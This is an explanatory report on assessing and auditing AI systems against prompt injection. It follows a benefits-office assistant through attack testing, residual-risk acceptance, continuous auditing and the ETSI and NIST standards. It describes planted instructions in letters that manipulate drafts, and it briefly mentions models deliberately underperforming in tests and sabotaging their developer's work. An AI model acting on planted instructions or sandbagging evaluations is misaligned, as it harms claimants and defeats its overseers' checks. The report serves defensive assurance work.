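Removing the permission is the only option that meets the office's limit for unreviewed email. Reviewed drafts still need protection, since caseworkers will approve some bad ones. The office adds a rule in ordinary software that holds back any draft containing a bank account or web address that is not on its own list. A manipulated draft could still wrongly tell someone that their claim is closed, but a phone call can correct that. Adding a filter would help a little, but the verdict shouldn't depend on it.

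### Retesting and accepting what is left

The assessors first test the new restriction by trying to send a message from the assistant's account. Then they rerun the attack letters, this time aimed at the drafts, and add ordinary letters to see how many genuine replies the new rule holds back.

The retest should also use letters that the developers have never seen, because a developer can fix the two known failures without fixing the weakness behind them. Apollo Research did this with Anthropic's filter, giving Anthropic some successful attacks to learn from and keeping others back for the retest. The improved filter caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it now missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught, which a retest limited to the old failures would not have revealed.

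Somebody then has to accept the residual risk. ETSI's specification on continuous auditing, TS 104 008, requires each system to have a named owner with the authority to spend money on reducing a risk or to accept it. At the benefits office this should be the head of the office, who can switch the assistant off and answers to claimants when it goes wrong. The software company can't accept the risk because it doesn't bear the harm, and the assessors can't because they need to stay independent of the decision.

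The head of the office signs a short statement accepting that a manipulated letter can still put a false claim into a summary or draft, probably a few times a year and possibly as often as 20. The statement also records that caseworkers have a separate list of documents to check against, and that the acceptance ends on 30 June 2027 or at the next significant change. If nobody with the authority to stop the assistant is willing to sign, the assistant should not run.

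### What the report has to contain

Most people who rely on the assessment will read only a summary, such as "the assistant resisted 97 per cent of attacks". A reader could draw several wrong conclusions from that sentence, even though it is true.

| Item | What the office's report records | What a reader may wrongly conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | The model version, standing instructions and permissions on the day of the test | The result covers the model that the AI company installed last week |
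| Scope | The assistant, its tools and the caseworker's screen, but not the AI company's servers | The assessors examined everything the office depends on |
| Attacker's assumed knowledge | The letter writers knew how the defences worked | A stranger would succeed just as often, or an insider no more often |
| Attempts | 40 letters, ten runs each | The assessors tried 400 different attacks |
| Results with uncertainty | 12 of 400 runs and 2 of 40 letters succeeded, with an interval of 1.4 to 16.5 per cent by letter | The true rate is 3 per cent |
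| Untested parts | Handwritten letters and letters in foreign languages | Those letters are safe too |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or an earlier change that calls for a new test | The result still holds in 2029 |

The details of a test can change how its headline result should be read. In an article on its filter, Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against three of its models with the filter on, in an evaluation by an outside company, Trajectory Labs. The evaluation consisted of 720 attempts, ten at each of 72 scenarios. By the rule of three, no successes in 720 independent attempts would put the true success rate below about 0.4 per cent. If attempts at the same scenario tend to end the same way, 72 is the better number to use, and the upper bound rises to about 4 per cent.

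Trajectory Labs had also tuned its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who tuned them against the current models might do better. The average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 per cent even without the filter, so the test is weak evidence for the filter. The rate for OpenAI's rival product, Codex, was 5.83 per cent, but according to a footnote, OpenAI had since released a new version that could change the result. The test left out the safeguards that both companies build into their own browser extensions. Anthropic published all of this, but a buyer would not learn it from the headline alone.

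### What calls for a new assessment

The acceptance ends early if anything the tests relied on changes. If the model version changes, the assessors need to rerun all the letters, including the ordinary ones, as ETSI's baseline standard also recommends for major updates. They need to do the same if the standing instructions change, because a sentence added to make replies friendlier may also make the assistant more likely to follow a planted request. If a tool or data source is added, they have to go back to the threat model before they test, since the addition may have opened a route that none of their letters use.

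After an incident, the assessors reproduce what happened, look for the same weakness elsewhere, and ask whether they rated the threat too low. When somebody publishes a new attack, they can start by testing a few letters based on it, then run a full retest if any of them works.

The office can use the two letters known to work to check for model changes that the AI company has not announced. Each week it runs each letter ten times on the test copy, and about 12 of the 20 runs should fool the model. If the number suddenly falls to 2 or rises to 20, the model or something around it has probably changed.

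ETSI's specification divides the triggers for testing again into planned ones, such as a date or an update, and reactive ones, such as a drop in performance or a security anomaly. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for autonomous robots, lists its own triggers and notes that the EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor those systems after sale and evaluate their "continuous compliance".

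### Continuous auditing under ETSI TS 104 008

The specification, published in January 2026, describes how to automate most of this repeated checking. The first step is scoping, in which the organisation collects every requirement that applies to the system into one document. If requirements conflict, the law comes first, then European standards written to support it, then industry practice and internal policy.

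In the second step, operationalisation, staff turn each requirement into something a program can measure. They name the quality concerned, such as privacy, and the risks to it, then choose a metric, a threshold, and how and how often to measure. They must justify the threshold by the way the organisation uses the system, and describe the uncertainty of the measurement, including any that comes from AI in the measuring tool. The people who will rely on the results approve this plan at the start and again after significant changes. The benefits office, for example, might check every hour how many messages the assistant's account has sent, with a threshold of zero.

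The remaining four steps form a loop. Software gathers evidence, such as logs and test results, compares it with the thresholds, and reports whether the system conforms. The organisation then issues, adjusts or withdraws the system's conformity status. Staff correct any fault, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked.

ETSI gives the example of a model that forecasts a retailer's sales. Every day, software calculates an index of how far current customer data has moved from the training data. The index reaches 0.27, above the limit of 0.20, and stays above it for three days. The system's status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)", and the provider has eight days to retrain the model. The example includes no rule for stopping the system during that time. The benefits office would need such a rule, because a wrong payment does more harm than an overstocked warehouse.

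In a yearly audit, by comparison, auditors spend a fixed period interviewing staff and reading documents, judge what they have found, and write a report. Someone checks the corrections later. A fault that appears at a random moment will wait an average of six months for the next yearly audit, but only three or four days for the next weekly check, if that check can detect it. ETSI (2026) argued in its announcement that one-off audits are no longer enough for systems that change through updates and retraining, as the benefits office's assistant does.

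Automation also saves work. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes automated checks based on the AI Act that reproduced every finding of a 72-hour manual audit of a chatbot. The checks took 18 hours, including 14 hours for people to review the failures that the software flagged. The comparison covers only one chatbot, and it can't show whether the checks and the auditors missed the same problems.

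The method comes from research. *Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2023) proposed certifying machine learning systems by continuous auditing, and *Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2026) applies ETSI's approach to the duties in the AI Act. Both researchers work at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute that chairs ETSI's working group on AI testing, so their support for the method is not independent. The AI Act doesn't require the method, but the specification's drafters expect that future European standards will probably require some form of continuous assessment.

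### What automated checks miss

The main objection to continuous auditing is that it covers only what a program can measure. Under ETSI's rules, a requirement can enter the process only if somebody can derive a metric from it and audit it continuously. In the first section's example, a program counts the personal data it detects in the outputs and logs of an assistant that summarises support tickets. If the assistant left a customer's complaint about fraud out of a summary, the status would still be "conformant".

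Some things that seem impossible to measure can be measured with a better test. The office learned in an interview that caseworkers approve forty drafts an hour without reading them, which a log of approvals could not prove. It could slip a clearly wrong draft into the queue every week, as Anthropic's experimenters did with commands, and count how often somebody stops it. But the office cannot measure whether it should be using claimants' letters for a given purpose, or whether its threat model has left out a route.

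The specification also lets an accepted risk drop out of the assessment. Once the head of the office had accepted the occasional false summary, the software would stop counting false summaries, and a new model version could make them ten times as common without affecting the status. The office should keep measuring the risks it has accepted, with the accepted level as the threshold.

The office can do both kinds of checking if it divides the work. Programs check the permissions, the logs and the known letters every week, and once a year people review the threat model, interview the caseworkers and write new attacks.

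## Choosing who does the assessment

The benefits office's plan needs people to review the threat model, interview caseworkers and write new attacks once a year. These reviewers could work for the software company, for the office itself or for an outside firm. The choice affects what they know, what they can examine and what they could lose by reporting bad news.

### Provider, customer or third party

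| | Software company (provider) | Benefits office (customer) | Outside firm (third party) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows the software and its past faults, but not the office's habits | Knows the claimants, the caseworkers and the harm an error does, but seldom employs anyone who can attack a language model | Knows current attacks from other clients' systems, but has to learn how the office works |
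| Access | Its own code and logs, but not the inside of the rented model | Its own settings, logs and staff, and whatever the contract lets it see of the supplier's | Whatever the other two agree to show |
| Cost | Hidden in the price of the product | Staff time and training | A separate fee, often a large one |
| Conflict of interest | Wants to keep the customer | The manager who bought the assistant wants it to go live | Wants the office to hire it again |

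The office has its own conflict of interest, which is easy to miss. It is independent of the software company, but it set up the login that opened every case record, so it would be reviewing its own work if it assessed that login. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the largest AI developers, cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own product under commercial pressure.

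A conflict of interest does more damage to some parts of an assessment than to others. Anybody can check in minutes whether the login can open a second claimant's record, but a team that hopes for a pass can get one on the attack tests by writing weak letters. The office can therefore leave permissions and logs to its own staff, and the fixed set of known attacks to the software company, which has to run it before each release anyway. An outside firm is worth its fee for the threat model, the new attacks and deciding what counts as a success.

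### What each level of access can support

An assessor who sees only outputs can send letters to the assistant and read its replies. That is enough to prove that an attack works and to estimate how often those letters succeed, but not to show that no letter could make the assistant open a stranger's record, since the assistant might open one without mentioning it. The assessor also may not know which model replied. Brundage and colleagues report that AI companies have switched to weaker models at busy times without telling evaluators, and have updated models in the middle of an evaluation, which invalidated the earlier results.

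Logs and documents show the assessor which records the assistant opened, and the login's settings show whether it could open a stranger's. Only documents can show some things, such as why the office collected the letters. The weakness of this evidence is that the party under assessment wrote it. An assessor can reduce this problem by checking a sample, for example by comparing the log entries for ten randomly chosen test letters with what the assistant did.

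Assessors can make stronger claims about the model itself if they have access to its internals. An outside assessor would need the model's probabilities to repeat the provider's membership inference test. Assessors who can switch off the model's safeguards can find out how bad the results would be if they failed. Those who can look inside the model can check for signs that it deliberately underperforms in tests, which is hard to detect from its replies alone. Only the AI company can grant most of this access, so the office's report should state which claims rely on the company's word.

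Laws do not always specify how assessors get access to a system. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on evidence in AI auditing, New York City's rules for hiring tools leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

At the end of 2025, AI companies still largely chose who assessed their models. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of leading models could only send prompts, as any customer can. Those with early access usually had a few weeks and sometimes only days. They worked under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and companies often declined to promise not to train on the test questions, which would spoil the questions for later use. In one of a few exceptions, Anthropic let METR, a non-profit evaluator, read the unredacted version of a report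 on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, so METR could comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

### A proposal for auditing AI companies

Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to use confidential information to verify the safety and security claims of the most advanced AI developers. They propose four levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit can tell how much the auditors checked for themselves.

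| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Differences between the documents and actual practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view of the model's workings, internal records, interviews with staff | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
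| 3, high | Several years | All models, processes and relevant staff | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware, surprise inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

They recommend level 1 for all advanced developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

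A city office will never commission such an audit, but the audit's level helps it decide how far to trust the AI company behind its assistant. A level 1 finding of "no evidence" of a danger means that a small team looked for a few weeks and accepted most of the company's statements without checking them.

The proposal covers the whole company because an accurate audit of one product can still mislead. A developer may have other versions of a model with fewer safeguards, or may store its model files insecurely even though its public service is well protected. Thieves who copied those files could run the model without the safeguards and rehearse letters to the benefits office as often as they liked, unmonitored.

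Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. But they acknowledge that a level 1 audit can detect little, and they place the best existing work, including METR's, at that level.

Brundage and colleagues take their conditions for independence mostly from financial auditing. They say lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, audit firms should not also sell it consulting, and people should wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. In other fields, an auditor's independence is questioned when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of its annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect this limit is too strict for AI because there are so few advanced developers to audit.

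A fee that stays the same whatever the verdict doesn't solve the problem either, since the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. Insurers could pay instead, or a regulator could pay from a common fund. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they want progress on an alternative by the end of 2026.

### Auditors whom the factory did not choose

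Some of the best evidence on who should choose the assessor comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly audit, and each factory picks and pays its own auditor. On paper, an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how honest the reports were and whether a different arrangement would make them more honest.

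The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and left the others under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 on average.
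- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, in unannounced visits that usually took place within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

The colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old rules. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors there reported that 7 per cent of readings were over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. Many had probably not taken all the measurements, because doing an audit properly cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant.

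Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants that had not hired it, so the improvement did not depend on better firms joining the scheme. The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

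The new rules did not end false reporting. Auditors still placed 39 per cent of their smoke readings just under the limit, while the colleges found 14 per cent there. Because the researchers changed four things together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, a higher fee without rechecks would leave room for bribes, and rechecks alone would do little if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency. The regulator's powers probably also mattered, since it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the study.

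A security assessment is harder to recheck than a chimney, because replies vary from run to run and models change, but the benefits office could still use the idea at little cost. A second firm could rerun eight of the assessors' 40 letters, chosen at random, on the same version of the assistant, and add a few of its own in case the originals were too weak. The first firm would have to know in advance that its work might be rechecked.

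### California's rules on independence

California, by contrast, lets a business choose and pay its own auditor but sets conditions on how the auditor works. The California Office of Administrative Law approved the rules in September 2025. The text in force since 1 January 2026 is in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026).

California requires a business to have a yearly cybersecurity audit if its use of personal data poses a significant risk to consumers' security. According to *Data Security*, a guide by the law firm ZwillGen, this covers any business that earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. It also covers a business with revenue of at least $26.625 million that handled the data of 250,000 Californian consumers, or the sensitive data of 50,000, in the previous year. Government bodies do not count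 as businesses, so the rules would not apply to a benefits office in California.

California requires the auditor to be a "qualified, objective, independent professional" who knows both cybersecurity and auditing. The auditor may be an employee if the most senior auditor reports to an executive who does not run the cybersecurity programme, and if that executive reviews the senior auditor's performance and sets their pay. Brundage and colleagues would not accept an employee as independent.

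Auditors, whether internal or external, must be free from the business's influence and must not take part in work they may have to assess, now or in a later audit. They may not write the business's security procedures, prepare its documents, help to run its security programme, or advise on the programme except in their audit findings. Under rules like these, a consultant who designed the benefits assistant's permissions could not audit them the following year.

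The text has no counterpart to the Gujarat reforms. It doesn't limit how many years an auditor may serve the same client, or how much of an audit firm's income may come from one business. It does require auditors to follow the accepted standards of their profession, some of which include such limits.

The rules on evidence are stricter. Each finding must rest mainly on specific evidence that the auditor considers appropriate, such as documents, samples, tests and interviews, rather than on managers' assertions. The business must provide any information in its control that the auditor requests as relevant. The report must explain why the evidence justifies the findings, describe the weaknesses in detail and give the business's timetable for fixing them. The lead auditor signs a statement that the review was independent and did not rely primarily on managers' assertions. The business and the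 auditor must both keep the documents for five years.

The audit covers whichever of eighteen parts of a security programme apply, from passwords to disaster recovery plans. None of them mentions AI, but one would have caught the benefits office's worst mistake, because the auditor has to check whether each "person, account, or application" can reach only the personal data it needs. Penetration testing is also on the list, but the rules do not mention instructions planted in letters, so whether anybody tests for them depends on the auditor, who may add topics.

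Each year an executive responsible for the audit certifies to the agency that the business has completed it. The executive declares under penalty of perjury that the information is correct and that the business made no attempt to influence the auditor's decisions. The certificate does not include the findings, so a Californian business whose honest audit found serious problems can certify it in the same words as one with a clean audit. The report goes to the executive in charge of cybersecurity. This arrangement is weaker than Gujarat's, where the regulator received the readings and could act on them.

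The first reports, covering 2027, are due by 1 April 2028 from businesses with revenue above $100 million in 2026. Businesses with revenue between $50 million and $100 million in 2027 have until 1 April 2029, and those with revenue below $50 million in 2028 have until 1 April 2030. Evidence on whether the conditions produce honest audits is therefore years away.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

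Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and ethnic groups, but does not test its security, for example by trying to attack it or make it leak data.

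The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. For tools that score candidates, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The paper *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that these measures cannot reliably detect bias because they ignore how scores are spread. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio is 1. But if the men in the upper half all have top marks and the women are barely above the median, an employer who interviews only the top tenth will see no women.

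Few audits appeared at first. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen in the first six months. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for the audit firm Eticas, collected published audits while building software to automate auditing. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they report problems with the data, the coverage of demographic groups and the measures. They had a product to offer, but their criticism of the measures fits the earlier critique.

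The State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, then examined how well the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in the December 2025 audit and criticised the handling of complaints. The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

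According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit. Inspectors can find little when an employer ignores the law, so the rule works best on employers that already comply. The city promised improvements, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

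A rule on security audits could avoid part of this problem by requiring organisations to register the systems they use, so an inspector has a list to check. California's yearly certificate does something similar for businesses, but a business that wrongly believes it is below the thresholds will not send one.

### Finding a competent assessor

An independent assessor who can't attack a language model is of little use to the benefits office. One way to judge competence is accreditation, in which a recognised body checks the firms that do the checking. ISO/IEC 42006, which the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. (For some high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act relies on its own officially designated assessors, called notified bodies.)

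ISO/IEC 42001 covers policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling risk. An accredited certifier has therefore shown that it can audit how an organisation manages AI, which is a different skill from writing a letter that fools an assistant. If the software company holds a certificate, the office has some assurance that the company has a procedure for managing the risks of new versions, but none about how the current version responds to planted instructions.

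Specialists in AI security are scarce, though their number is growing. *AI and software cyber security market analysis* (2025), from the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, counted 66 UK firms that offered to secure AI systems, only 14 of which did nothing else. A later government study counted 111. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the safety of advanced AI models at specialised non-profits and government institutes.

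DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (July 2026) reports a survey that fifty AI security providers answered between November 2025 and January 2026. Penetration testing was the service they mentioned most, sometimes in versions adapted to AI, such as attacks on a model's behaviour. Smaller firms typically offered only one or two AI services.

Providers covered the design and development of AI systems best, and 77 per cent had at least one service with a main aim of helping customers test and evaluate their systems. They covered systems already in use less well. No single service was common at that stage, and many firms described methods that were still experimental. Sixteen per cent offered no help with security updates, and 27 per cent offered none with disposing of data and models. These gaps matter to the benefits office because it has to assess a finished product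 and keep assessing it.

Providers charged £50,000 or more a year per customer for 37 per cent of their AI security services and nothing for 35 per cent. Only 7 per cent of ordinary software security services cost £50,000 or more. Some providers said their AI security services were still at the proof-of-concept stage, which may explain why some were free. The ministry concludes from the range of prices that cost is less likely to be a significant barrier for small organisations. That is optimistic, because a free service may not be the one the office needs.

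The survey recorded what services firms say they sell and did not assess their quality. Firms volunteered to take part, described their own services and responded to short summaries of the government's security principles. The sample is also small, although it equals nearly half the number of firms in the later count.

The benefits office can test each candidate firm's competence before signing a contract. It still has the original version of the assistant, with the login that opened every record and a known weakness to planted instructions. It can set this version up with made-up records and give each firm a day with it. A firm that finds neither fault should not get the job.

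## Turning a security principle into a checkable requirement

The benefits office could write its own requirements because it knew its assistant, its letters and its caseworkers. Someone writing a rule for every office in a country has to choose words that make sense for systems they will never examine, and to expect that some organisations will do as little as they can to comply.

### Four forms of rule

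A rule-writer who wants AI systems to be secure can prescribe a measure, a process, a measured result or an audit.

A requirement that prescribes a specific measure is the easiest to check. ETSI's 2026 specification for the computers that run AI prohibits remote access to root-level accounts, which have full control of a machine (Help Net Security, *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, 2026). An inspector can test this in minutes by trying to log in from outside, but a firm can still comply on paper by giving nearly the same powers to an account with another name. How long a rule stays useful depends on the measure it prescribes. A rule requiring developers to mark trusted text for the model would already be out of date, because the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues defeated that defence. A rule that limits permissions stays useful longer because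 it works whatever the attacker writes.

A rule can instead require a process, such as threat modelling. The inspector can check that a threat model exists, who signed it and when. But a firm can produce one in an afternoon by copying OWASP's list into a template, and an inspector who doesn't know the system may not notice. Process rules stay useful as attacks change because firms should consider current attacks each time they repeat the process.

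A rule can set a measurable limit, for example that planted instructions may succeed in at most 1 per cent of attempts. An inspector can then compare a firm's result with the limit, and the firm can choose how to meet it. But a firm can also meet the limit by testing with weak attacks or defining success narrowly, so the rule has to specify the test as well as the limit. Such rules become outdated quickly, because attackers improve and developers train their models on the published test prompts.

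An audit rule leaves the judgement to an auditor. It is easy to check that a report exists and who signed it, but much harder to check whether the auditor examined the system properly. Factories in Gujarat, for example, complied on paper by hiring lenient auditors. The wording of an audit rule rarely needs updating, because auditors can try new attacks every year, but each report goes out of date when the supplier changes the model.

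The best form for a requirement depends on the threat. For the benefits office's login, a prescribed measure is enough, because the settings either allow access to a stranger's record or don't. Resistance to manipulated letters varies from run to run, so a rule about it needs a measured result. Only an auditor who knows the subject can judge whether the threat model has left out a route of attack.

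### The text of EN 304 223

The European standard EN 304 223, which ETSI adopted in December 2025, mostly prescribes processes and documents. Its text comes from the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which ETSI turned first into a technical specification and then into a standard. The standard has 72 numbered provisions under 13 principles. At least one requirement ("shall") appears in 49 of them, and the other 23 contain only recommendations ("should").

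| Phase | Principle | Mainly for | Provisions with "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | Developers, operators, data custodians | 4 of 5 |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as function | Developers, operators | 8 of 9 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, operators | 5 of 7 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators | 1 of 5 |
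| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, operators, data custodians | 6 of 7 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators | 5 of 6 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, operators, data custodians | 6 of 6 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers | 3 of 6 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators | 2 of 6 |
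| Deployment | 10. Inform and support users and affected people | Not stated, but the provisions mostly address operators | 4 of 5 |
| Maintenance | 11. Maintain updates and fixes | Developers, operators | 2 of 4 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | Developers, operators | 1 of 4 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developers, operators | 2 of 2 |

Only four of the 15 provisions under the principles on human responsibility, testing and monitoring are mandatory, probably because the right way to test or monitor depends on the system, while every organisation can keep an inventory. Some provisions mix "shall" and "should". For example, developers and operators "shall" analyse threats, but their threat modelling "should" cover attacks such as data poisoning. An organisation that considered only stolen passwords could argue that it had met the requirement.

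ETSI assigns duties by role. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators embed it in their infrastructure or maintain it, whether for themselves or for others under contract. Data custodians control who may use the data and protect its integrity. In the benefits office's case, the AI company and the software company are developers, the office is a system operator, and the department that decides who may see case records is a data custodian. An organisation can have several roles. If the software company also runs the assistant for the office, it is an operator too, and the company and the office might each leave the testing to the other unless the contract assigns it.

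Claimants fit none of these roles, and it is hard to find them in the groups that the standard is meant to protect. End-users are the employees and consumers who use a system, whereas claimants only write letters. ETSI also refers to "affected entities", but defines them as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. The "not" is probably a slip, but it is in the UK code as well. Read literally, it excludes people whose benefits depend on what the assistant writes. The duty to explain how the system uses people's data covers only end-users, so under the standard the office owes that explanation to its caseworkers and not to claimants. (The GDPR requires it to inform claimants anyway.)

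### From a provision to a pass condition

Provision 5.1.2-6 requires an AI system's permissions on other systems to be "only provided as required for functionality" and "risk assessed". The office's original login broke this rule because it gave access to every case record in the city.

Most cases are less clear, because the provision doesn't define functionality. If the office described the assistant's function as answering any question about any claim, the assistant would need that login. The office should therefore list the assistant's tasks before anybody reviews the permissions, and somebody other than the person who set up the login should approve the list. After the changes that followed the tests, the list has only three tasks, which are to find the record of the claimant who sent the letter, summarise the letter and draft a reply for a caseworker.

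ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) suggests measures for each provision in several hypothetical settings, including a local council's chatbot that handles planning applications. For permissions, it suggests listing every connection to another system and asking a security specialist what harm each could do, including when the AI system uses the connections in the wrong order. This covers the requirement that permissions be "risk assessed". The council can test whether a permission is required by removing it and checking whether the work still gets done.

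| Words of the provision | Test | Record | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "permissions granted to the AI system" | Export the assistant's permissions directly from each connected system, instead of relying on the software company's manual | The exports, with dates | There is an export for every system in the inventory |
| "as required for functionality" | On the test copy, remove one permission at a time and run the same 50 ordinary letters. Then use the assistant's login to try to open other claimants' records and send an email | The approved task list, the result of each removal and the log of refused attempts | Removing any remaining permission makes a listed task fail, and the systems refuse every forbidden attempt |
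| "risk assessed" | A specialist who did not set up the login describes the worst an attacker could do with each permission | The assessment, signed and dated | Every permission has an entry that is newer than the last change to the permissions |

Two assessors who follow this table should reach the same verdict. They don't need a success rate or confidence interval, because the deployment fails if even one forbidden record opens.

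But the table would not have caught the assistant's power to send routine email without review, because the assistant needed that permission to send receipts, which was one of its tasks. Even if a specialist had rated the risk as severe, the office would not have been in breach, because the provision sets no limit on risk. Another provision requires operators to apply controls "in line with their corporate risk tolerance" and lets them take cost into account. The office removed the permission only because it had set its own limit on irreversible harm, which the standard doesn't require.

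### The provisions on testing

Under provision 5.2.5-1, developers have to test every model, application and system they release "as part of a security assessment process". ETSI defines "risk assessment" and "threat modelling" but not "security assessment". It also doesn't specify which attacks to try, how many times to try them or what counts as a pass. The software company could send the assistant ten malicious letters, see eight succeed, release the product anyway and still meet the wording of this provision.

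It would probably have broken provision 5.1.2-2, which requires developers and operators to design systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". This is the closest the standard comes to requiring a result, but nobody can apply it as written. No language model withstands every attack, so an assessor has to decide what attack success rate is low enough, and two assessors may decide differently.

Operators have a separate duty to test before deployment, with the developer's support. ETSI's guide interprets this duty as covering functional, performance and security tests, but the provision itself doesn't mention security, so an office might claim to have met it by checking only the tone of the drafts. Operators must also repeat evaluations of any released model they intend to use. Developers "should" share their findings but don't have to, so the benefits office might have to test the assistant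 without knowing what the software company had found.

Provision 5.2.5-2.1 recommends that developers and operators use "independent security testers with technical skills relevant to their AI systems". A firm can ignore this and still claim to meet every requirement. ETSI doesn't define "independent", so a firm can also use testers from another of its own departments and claim to have followed the recommendation. For a chatbot, ETSI's guide suggests accredited outside penetration testers and, in a separate entry, extending the yearly test to cover instructions planted in uploaded PDFs. These suggestions are close to what the benefits office needs, but they are only examples.

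Leaving out a pass mark is reasonable because the standard applies to both the benefits office and the library, and an attack success rate that is harmless at the library could cost a claimant money at the office. Any single number would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. But ETSI could have required each operator to set its own number. Such a provision might read: "Before testing, the system operator shall record which attacks it will try, how many times, and what result counts as a pass. It shall not deploy the system if the result is worse." An inspector with no knowledge of language models could check that the criterion is dated before the test. Operators would have to put their targets in writing, though they could still choose easy ones.

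### The unpublished conformance specification

ETSI has planned a specification, TS 104 216, to help assessors check AI systems against these provisions, and EN 304 223 cites it as guidance on conformance assessment. The specification was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov, a site that carries government news. It was not among the four documents featured in mid-2026 on ETSI's *TC SAI*, the page of the responsible committee, and ETSI does not appear to have published it by early December. It is therefore unknown how the specification will turn the provisions into checks.

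The guide doesn't cover how to verify conformity, and organisations may meet the provisions by means other than those it suggests. Until the specification, TS 104 216, is published, two competent assessors can write different tests for the same provision and disagree about whether the same assistant complies. Publication may not end such disagreements, because EN 304 223 lists TS 104 216 as an informative reference, which is not necessary for conformance. A firm could reject the specification's tests and still claim to meet the standard.

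### NIST's catalogue of controls

In the United States, NIST is starting from checks that already exist. Its SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies have used for years. A companion volume lists, for each control, what an assessor should examine, whom to interview and what to test. The control on least privilege sets almost the same requirement as ETSI's provision on permissions. An optional addition requires the organisation to review privileges regularly and remove any that nobody needs, and leaves a blank for how often. If the benefits office wrote "every three months" in the blank, an assessor could check the dates of the reviews.

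An overlay is a selection of controls from the catalogue, adapted to one kind of system. *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) describes the plan for AI overlays that NIST announced in August 2025. Mondaq's *NIST releases draft framework for AI cybersecurity, solicits public comment* lists generative AI, AI agents and predictive AI (models that classify or forecast) among the intended uses. NIST also wants to match its controls to its existing advice for AI developers.

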